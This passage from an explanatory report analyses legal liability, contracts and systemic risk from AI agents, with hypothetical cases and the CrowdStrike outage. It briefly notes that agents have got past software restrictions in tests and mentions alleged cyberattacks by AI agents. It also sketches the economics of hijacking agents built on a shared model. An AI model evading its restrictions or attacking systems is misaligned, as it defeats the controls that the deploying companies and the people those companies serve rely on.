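If Keller lived in England, she couldn't use the EU directive. A claim over online software would also be doubtful under the UK's product liability statute, which defines a product as goods or electricity, so she would probably depend on negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers unintended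 harm.

The taskforce concludes that existing contract and negligence law can deal with most cases. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) sets out the taskforce's reasoning. AI is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Under vicarious liability, an employer is often liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer was not at fault. That rule doesn't extend to AI, because it requires another legal person who is liable. An employer could still be vicariously liable for a clerk who misused an AI agent.

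The final version, unlike the January draft, also discusses "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. An organisation can't discharge such a duty by handing the work to someone else, and it will probably be liable for harm its AI causes even if it used the AI carefully. If a hospital had arranged Keller's oxygen as part of her treatment, she might not have to prove that anyone was careless. Whether a separate delivery company owes the same duty is less certain.

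Two other additions could affect her claim:

- Several careless parties may contribute to one injury although none of them alone was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why a claimant couldn't then succeed by showing that a party made a material contribution. This might help if, say, the agent's error and a pharmacy's late backup cylinder both worsened Keller's injury.
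- A court can reduce damages for a claimant's own carelessness. If Keller had seen a text message about the cancellation and ignored it, she might receive less, although a court would be slow to blame a seriously ill patient.

A developer or deployer is liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to the summary of the statement in Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*. Whether such acts were foreseeable depends on the AI's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how closely people supervised it or should have. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

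Whether an agent's mistake was foreseeable depends largely on how a court describes it. Nobody could have predicted that a hospice would email about a patient with the same name, but a scheduling agent cancelling the wrong delivery is a predictable error. The broader description seems right because the precaution is the same whatever prompts the mistake. However, Reed and colleagues cite an argument that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the AI is explainable or transparent.

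The statement is not law, although English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Part of the taskforce's job is to promote the use of English law, so it was unlikely to conclude that English law is inadequate. Courts have not yet tested most of the statement's conclusions.

### How an indemnity moves the cost

Suppose a court in the EU finds both the home-care company and the agent supplier liable for Keller's €80,000. If they are jointly and severally liable, she can collect the whole sum from either company, and the two then settle between themselves how to split it. The court might consider the supplier 75% responsible because its software didn't check patient numbers, and the home-care company 25% responsible because it had switched off confirmation calls.

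| What the companies' contract provides | Home-care company bears | Agent supplier bears | Keller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | €20,000 | €60,000 | €80,000 |
| Full indemnity from the supplier | €0 | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| The supplier's liability to the company capped at €50,000 | €30,000 | €50,000 | €80,000 |
| Full indemnity from the home-care company | €80,000 | €0 | €80,000 |

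In the capped case, Keller might collect all €80,000 from the home-care company, which would then recover €50,000 from the supplier. If she collected from the supplier instead, the contract would need to let the supplier recover €30,000 from the home-care company, because a cap on what the supplier owes its customer doesn't automatically give it that right.

The last column assumes that at least one company can pay. If the home-care company went bankrupt, Keller could claim the full amount from the supplier, even if the home-care company had promised to indemnify the supplier. The company that made that promise would have no money to honor it, so an indemnity needs insurance or a solvent company behind it.

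The supplier may also be unable to pass its share on to the model provider, which is why A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls application developers and deployers the "squeezed middle".

### Public duties that stay with each company

Keller's claim compensates her after the injury. Regulators impose other duties on the companies whether or not anyone gets hurt. A contract can assign the work of meeting those duties, and sometimes the cost, but a company that fails in its own duty still has to answer to the regulator.

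The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The amendments also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

The oxygen agent's classification depends on its job. It probably falls within the listed uses if it assesses, on the public health service's behalf, whether patients should keep receiving oxygen, but probably doesn't if it only plans delivery van routes.

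| The provider of a high-risk system must | Its deployer must |
|---|---|
| Manage risks and test the system | Follow the instructions for use |
| Design it so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Complete the required assessment before sale | Ensure that data it supplies is relevant |
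| Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | Monitor its use, and suspend it and tell the provider if it presents a serious risk |

The home-care company could pay the supplier to store the logs. But if the supplier deleted them after 30 days, the company would have failed in its own duty, and its claim against the supplier would not be a defence. The company could also become a provider by accident, and take on a provider's duties, if it bought an agent sold only for route planning and used it to decide which patients remained eligible. The authority schedule should therefore name the uses that would have this effect and forbid them unless both sides consent.

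Since August 2025, providers that place new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to give companies building on those models information about the models' capabilities and limitations. The agent supplier has a right to expect this information even if its agreement with the model provider doesn't mention it.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar argument. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly at fault. If Keller's case arose in California, the home-care company couldn't blame the agent, but it could present evidence that the supplier had released a faulty update the night before. Article 10 of the UNCITRAL model law rests on a similar idea, that using an automated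 system doesn't by itself excuse a failure to obey the law.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It covers decisions about consumers in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and health care, if the technology's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision. It will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

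Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the law's duties for developers and deployers. The developer must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, known risks, training data and material updates. The deployer must tell consumers that it uses the system, explain decisions that go against them and describe their rights. Both must keep records for at least three years. A notice that Keller's deliveries had stopped might have saved her from injury if it had arrived before her cylinders ran out.

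A home-care company in Colorado should check whether the state's new law fully covers it. Goodwin reports that the law narrows the exemptions for health-care organisations, while Holland & Knight (2026) describes added accommodations for organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The state attorney general enforces the new law and usually has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation. Consumers can't sue under it, though they can still sue under anti-discrimination laws.

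Colorado restricts indemnities for those discrimination claims. A court divides liability between developer and deployer by relative fault. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* quotes a clause that voids any contract term protecting a company from liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. Goodwin expects this to encourage both sides to test their systems, since neither can pay the other to assume its liability. The ban would not cover an indemnity for an injury like Keller's.

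The Colorado rule also removes joint and several liability, which can leave a victim worse off. Suppose a lender's agent rejects an applicant because of her race, and a court awards her $100,000, placing 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the lender. If the developer is bankrupt, she can collect only $40,000.

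## Why sound contracts can still leave systemic risk

A victim who wins in court against a bankrupt developer still won't be paid in full, and better drafting can't change that. Suppose every contract in the payment agent's supply chain is as good as the parties can make it, with no loopholes in the authority schedule, a working stop switch and a generous liability cap. The companies that signed would be well protected, but their whole sector could still stop working.

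### Harm to people outside the contract

The agent supplier could release each update to a few customers first and check the results for two weeks before releasing it to everyone else. Suppose this precaution costs $1 million a year. By preventing faulty updates, it reduces expected annual losses by $400,000 for the supplier and its customers, and by $3 million for outsiders. These outsiders include employees of vendors whose payments would have arrived late, and the small firms that sell to those vendors.

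Spending $1 million to save $3.4 million is worthwhile for society as a whole. But the supplier and its customers would be $600,000 worse off, so they won't buy the precaution, however well they negotiate. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a deal an externality.

In theory, the outsiders could contribute the missing $600,000. If 3,000 of them each stood to save $1,000, $200 from each would be enough. But most of them have never heard of the agent supplier, and each would do best by letting the others pay.

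Liability is a more realistic answer, and it doesn't have to return the whole cost. If the parties expect to pay a share *f* of the outsiders' losses, the precaution is worth buying once

$400,000 + *f* × $3 million ≥ $1 million

which means a share of 20% or more. An insurer could have a similar effect by charging less to suppliers that release updates in stages.

Mayer Brown expects outsiders to sue over agents, because agents deal with them directly, and warns that such claims could quickly become very significant. One of its examples is a marketing agent that disparages a competitor. The competitor knows who harmed it and can afford a lawyer, but a warehouse worker whose wages are late because a customer's payment agent stalled may know neither the cause nor the company responsible. If the law allows claims for half of the outsiders' losses, and people pursue a third of those, the parties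 pay about 17% of the losses, which is just too little to make the precaution worthwhile.

Zhang and Xu find the same gap in their economic model of agents that work inside users' accounts. The agent's provider gains only part of the benefit of making the agent safer, so it spends less on safety than would be best for everyone. Their simulations are illustrative and don't show how large the gap is in any real market.

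### A supplier that can't pay everyone

Liability terms protect customers only if the supplier can pay what it owes. Suppose the agent supplier has grown to 400 customers and has $20 million available for claims, including its insurance. One defect costs each customer $250,000, so the claims total $100 million. The supplier goes bankrupt, and each customer recovers $50,000 of its $250,000 loss.

Negotiating a higher liability cap would not help here. With a cap of one year's fees, each customer could claim $120,000, for a total of $48 million. With a cap of five years' fees, each could claim the full $250,000. Either way, 400 customers share $20 million and each gets $50,000. A high cap is valuable when one customer has a loss, but worth much less when they all do. Outsiders with valid claims would usually share the same money. If they were owed another $100 million, everyone would get ten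 cents on the dollar under the higher cap.

The shortage of money also affects how much care the supplier takes beforehand. A company is judgment proof to the extent that it can't pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell argues that such a company takes too little care because it treats a very large loss as if it were only as large as its own assets.

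In simplified notation, let *x* be the amount spent on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *L* the harm and *A* the company's assets. Society would want the company to choose the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

but if the company must pay for all harm it causes, up to the limit of its assets, it will minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*A*, *L*)

Suppose the supplier's defect has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and better testing for $500,000 would cut that to 1%. The testing would reduce expected harm by 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, so it is worth buying. But the supplier can lose only $20 million, so the testing would save it only 1% of that, or $200,000, and it doesn't buy the testing. The supplier would need assets of $50 million for its expected savings to cover the cost.

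Shavell also compared this rule, strict liability, with negligence, under which a careful company owes nothing. Negligence gives the supplier somewhat more reason to test, because proper testing would remove its entire expected liability of 2% × $20 million, or $400,000. That is still less than the testing costs, but a supplier with $25 million would now pay for it. But to apply negligence, a court has to know what proper testing of an agent looks like.

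A judgment-proof supplier also has little reason to buy insurance. Insuring fully against the defect would cost at least $2 million a year, of which only $400,000 would protect the supplier's own money. The other $1.6 million would pay for compensation that customers would otherwise never receive.

A supplier's owners have more at stake than the money in its accounts. If they expect future profits worth another $40 million and would lose those in a bankruptcy, they have $60 million at risk, and the testing saves them $600,000. So a healthy, growing supplier may take proper care even if it couldn't pay every claim. A supplier already close to failing has much less to lose and is also the most likely to cut its testing budget.

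### Remedies that arrive late

A contract gives the manufacturer several responses to a faulty agent, but some are very slow. The table shows how many payments the agent could send during each response time at its full speed of 30 a minute. The times are assumptions, and the manufacturer's account would be empty long before the last one had passed.

| Response | Time before it takes effect | Payments in that time |
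|---|---|---|
| Limit in the payment software | Immediate | None above the limit |
| The manufacturer's own stop switch | 10 seconds | 5 |
| Request to the supplier | 1 hour | 1,800 |
| Emergency court order | 3 days | About 130,000 |
| Notice of breach, with 30 days to correct it | 30 days | About 1.3 million |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that courts answer legal questions about agents slowly, after the harm has occurred, and through processes cut off from the digital systems where it happened. The paper mentions California's lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state filed the suit on 16 November 2026, four months after that attack.

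Disputes about agents will probably take longer than most. According to Mayer Brown, the outcome may depend on how the contract allocates fault, how engineers designed and trained the model, what instructions the user gave and what safeguards the industry considers normal. Proving each of these requires documents or expert witnesses, and in the payment example three companies each hold part of the evidence.

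A late remedy can still prevent harm, because a supplier that expects to pay in three years has a reason to be careful today. Slow courts are therefore a bigger problem for compensation than for deterrence. They do weaken deterrence if the supplier expects to sell the business before the case is decided, or if the evidence is likely to disappear by then.

Limits in software avoid the delay. Blycha and colleagues propose extending them beyond what a single company can impose. In their design, an independent register links each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. Software checks each act as it happens against the relevant contracts and current law, and withdrawing the agent's authority serves as a kill switch. This could help most when agents from different companies deal with each other, since the manufacturer's payment software can't check whether a vendor's agent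 has authority to agree to anything. The design is still only a proposal. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of its limits and practical testing as one of the open questions.

Software limits may not hold, since agents have found ways past restrictions in tests. Even a limit that holds covers only one company. If 1,000 manufacturers use the same faulty agent, each with an hourly limit of $250,000, they could together send $250 million to the wrong accounts in the first hour without any of them exceeding its limit.

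### When everyone uses a stop right at once

Suppose those 1,000 manufacturers each pay 100 invoices a day, averaging $4,000, for a total of $400 million a day. One morning a trade paper reports that the agent has sent $250,000 of one manufacturer's money to strangers, and nobody knows why yet.

A finance manager who thinks there is a 1% chance that her company is next faces an expected loss of $2,500. Switching the agent off for two days costs roughly $700, because she has to pay a clerk $40 an hour for about 17 hours. She stops the agent, which is the right decision for her company. But the other 999 finance managers make the same calculation, and 1,000 companies need an extra clerk the same morning. If only half of them find one, $200 million a day in payments doesn't reach vendors, even though the agent made mistakes at only one company.

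Banks have faced, and partly solved, a comparable problem with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. These contracts commonly let a company terminate early if the bank on the other side fails. The company can then work out what it is owed, sell any assets the bank had pledged and sign a replacement contract elsewhere. This is sensible protection for one company. But when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, most of its derivatives counterparties terminated within weeks. Terminations on that scale can destroy what is left of a failed bank's business, and sales of the pledged assets can push prices down for everyone who holds similar ones.

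In 2014, 18 large banks agreed to sign a protocol written by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, their trade body. When authorities take over a failing bank, the protocol delays early termination of its derivatives contracts, usually by no more than two business days. During this stay, the authorities can move the contracts to a healthy bank. If they don't and the failed bank stops paying, its counterparties can still terminate.

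No company wanted to be the only one to give up its right. Investment funds had particular reason to refuse, since they owe their clients the best protection they can get. In 2017, US regulators required the largest banks to put similar terms in their contracts, so funds that wanted to trade with those banks had to accept them. The authorities have not yet used the stays on a failing bank of Lehman's size.

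Applying the two-day stay on terminating derivatives contracts to AI agents unchanged would be a mistake. A derivatives contract mostly does no new damage while a party waits to terminate it, but a faulty payment agent keeps sending money to strangers, and nobody should have to keep it running for two days to protect the rest of the sector.

Companies can agree in advance on a reduced mode between full operation and a complete stop. In that mode, the payment software might allow only payments of up to $2,000 to vendors whose bank details haven't changed for a year. The smallest vendors would still get paid, and the agent would have far fewer chances to do harm. This works if the agent misreads new account numbers, but not if the payment software itself has failed.

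They can also coordinate the restart. After a two-day stop, each agent has 200 invoices waiting and could pay them in under seven minutes. If all 1,000 agents restart at 9 a.m., the banks receive 30,000 payments a minute, and any remaining fault spreads everywhere again. The supplier could restart 50 customers first, then the rest over a day.

Contracts can solve part of this problem if most of the sector uses the same supplier, because that supplier can offer all its customers the same terms for a reduced mode and a staggered restart. If the agents come from ten suppliers, somebody has to coordinate them. A trade association could try, but competitors that agree on when to pay their vendors may run into competition law.

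### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage is a good test of how contracts cope with a failure that hits many companies at once, although no AI agent caused it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon security software that made Windows computers crash repeatedly. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* puts the number of computers at more than 8.5 million and the estimated cost to affected companies at $5.4 billion. By 24 July, about 97% of the machines were thought to be working again. According to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026), the outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines.

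Delta Air Lines says it cancelled more than 7,000 flights and lost about $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. CrowdStrike's lawyers had already said the contract capped any liability at single-digit millions. If they are right, Delta could recover less than 2% of its claimed loss.

In the latest reported ruling in Delta's case, on 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta alleges that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, and CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong". AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that the judge found this sufficient to state a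 claim. She also let Delta pursue a claim that CrowdStrike had entered the airline's computers without permission.

Reports disagree about who won. Reuters says Delta can pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stresses that the judge dismissed claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices. Transportation Today suggests that the cap will limit any damages, and AirlineGeeks says both the contract and state law cap them. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, which relies largely on CrowdStrike's account, adds that Georgia law restricts non-contract claims for purely financial loss.

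The ruling decided only which claims could continue, under a standard that favours the company bringing them. Delta still has to prove gross negligence, and even if it does, it may face an argument about the cap. In March 2026, almost 20 months after the outage, the two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* section of CrowdStrike's annual report.

Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, sued it for costs such as hotels, new flights and lost wages. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2025 because US law bars state-law claims related to an airline's services, even if the defendant is the airline's software supplier. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*).

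In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Western District of Texas wrote that if security suppliers had to pay for disrupted flights, they would have an incentive to change their practices for airlines, and probably to charge more. He treated this as a reason to dismiss the case, because Congress wanted to keep state law from influencing airline services. Economists would call these effects the purpose of liability, since the price of the software would then include the harm it might do to outsiders.

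The Texas decision dismissing a second lawsuit over the CrowdStrike outage rests on a law about airlines, so it wouldn't by itself block a claim from a hospital patient. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* therefore seems too broad in concluding that the decision effectively shields CrowdStrike from consumer suits. Delta's passengers also have a contract with Delta, and a judge ruled in January that some of their claims against the airline could go ahead, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026).

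So far, those who lost an estimated $5.4 billion have recovered little of it from CrowdStrike. The company recorded about $178 million in outage-related expenses over two financial years, after insurance, including its own legal and professional costs. It describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says insurance covers all of them. Customers' own insurers haven't always paid quickly either. Two years after the outage, United Airlines' cyber insurer was still arguing that it owed nothing because others had already compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

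Contract terms and the general law, rather than insolvency, limited recovery from CrowdStrike. Reuters reports that the company's shares fell 32% in 11 days, wiping out $25 billion of market value. That implies it was still worth about $53 billion, so it could probably have raised $5.4 billion.

The fall in the share price is also the best evidence against this argument. Within days and without a trial, the supplier lost almost five times the estimated harm in market value. A supplier that fears such a loss has a strong reason to test its updates, whatever its contracts say. But the shares had passed their pre-outage price by early 2025, and none of the lost value went to stranded passengers. A small agent supplier with no listed shares would not face the same pressure.

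### Public measures that could fill the gaps

Governments can make rules for companies that have never signed a contract with each other. Four measures are often discussed, and there is a serious objection to each.

| Measure | Gap it could fill | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Contract remedies are too slow or protect one company at a time | A false alarm also stops agents that work properly |
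| Compulsory insurance | Outsiders go unpaid and suppliers go bankrupt | One common failure could bankrupt the insurers |
| Independent audits | Customers can't see a supplier's weaknesses | The supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Concentration limits | Too many companies depend on one model | Some companies may have to use a worse model |

**Circuit breakers.** Stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall too far. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets with AI agents need something similar, such as a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research, along with whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. Circuit breakers have had mixed results on exchanges. US stock markets paused on four days in March 2020 and reopened each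 time. China introduced a breaker in January 2016 that tripped on two of its first four trading days, and regulators dropped it within a week. Many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell before the breaker halted trading, and software agents could learn to do this faster than people.

A circuit breaker for supplier payments would be harder to build, because the manufacturers don't pay their vendors through an exchange. The nearest equivalent is the payment system that banks share. Its operator could hold agents' payments to new accounts for an hour if requests to recall payments suddenly rose tenfold. The operator would have to know which payments came from agents, but banks say they can't yet reliably identify agents. The breaker also couldn't recover instant payments that were already final.

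**Compulsory insurance.** Many countries require drivers to have insurance for the people they injure, because a careless driver may be unable to pay. US law also requires airlines to insure against injuries caused by operating their aircraft, as the US District Court for the Western District of Texas noted. A similar rule for agent suppliers would provide money to pay the claims of people like Keller, the patient who lost her oxygen deliveries.

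Insurance could also correct the incentive that Shavell identified. In the example of the $100 million defect, an insurer would have to charge at least $2 million a year without the extra testing but only about $1 million with it, so the $500,000 test would pay for itself. Even the $2 million premium is only about 4% of the supplier's $48 million yearly revenue. But the incentive works only if the insurer can tell whether the supplier tests. If it can't, it charges the same price either way, and the fully covered supplier has even less reason to test than it had when its own $20 million was at risk.

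Because a shared failure could exhaust an insurer's reserves, the scheme might also need a government promise to cover losses above some amount. Some suppliers may be unable to afford the scheme. Law360's *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* quotes a lawyer's warning, after a 2026 ruling involving the software company Blackbaud, that insuring every customer's losses could become prohibitively expensive for companies with many clients. The article also includes a prediction that suppliers will respond by tightening their contracts. Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that strict liability for companies that deploy agents would discourage the use of agents altogether unless there is a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

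A narrower requirement is easier to defend. It would cover physical injury to outsiders and perhaps provide a fixed sum to small firms that miss payroll, while large customers would arrange their own protection. The total would be smaller, and the money would go to people who had no chance to negotiate.

**Independent audits.** An insurer or a court needs a way to tell whether a supplier was careful, and an outside audit could provide one. It might also save 400 customers from running the same tests separately. Zhang and Xu suggest rewarding certification by barring platforms from turning away a certified agent merely for being automated, while letting them refuse an uncertified one. If banks followed this rule, a supplier that skipped the audit would risk losing access to its customers' accounts, which may be a stronger incentive than the distant threat of a lawsuit.

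Auditors depend on the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage investments paid credit-rating agencies to rate those investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A regulator could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund financed by suppliers.

Auditing one supplier also reveals little about the sector. Because knowledge is scattered, as Reed and colleagues describe, an auditor would need access to the model provider and the deployer as well as the supplier. Even then, a hundred suppliers could each pass while all depending on the same model. A single official test might make matters worse if every supplier adjusted its agent to pass it and all the agents ended up with the same blind spot.

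Nagaraj and Lee argue for limiting dependence on any single model, and their argument is stronger for deliberate attacks than for accidents. Suppose an attacker spends $5 million finding a way to hijack agents built on one model, however many companies use it, and then makes $2,000 from each company. With 1,000 companies on the model, the attacker would lose $3 million. With 10,000, the attacker would make a profit of $15 million. A limit of 2,500 companies per model would leave no profit, if the estimates were right and the same method didn't work on other models.

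For accidents, a limit makes total failure less likely but partial failure more likely. It could also force some companies to use a less reliable model.

A limit on a sector's reliance on one model would also be hard to enforce. Banking rules generally stop a bank from having more than a quarter of its core capital at risk with one borrower, which each bank can check for itself, but a manufacturer can't check what share of its sector uses a given model. A register like the one Blycha and colleagues propose could provide that share if it recorded the model behind each agent. The regulator would still have to decide whether to measure the share by companies, payments or money, and which customers must stop using a model that becomes too popular.

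Requiring companies to have a working alternative may be more practical than limiting a model's market share. Breeden asked whether key financial firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch. She also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions in a crisis, citing a Ukrainian banking programme launched in 2022. Regulators could start with services that people can't do without for a week, such as wages, supplier payments and oxygen deliveries. They could require each company to demonstrate its backup once a year, on the same day as its competitors, to test whether shared backups can serve them all at once.
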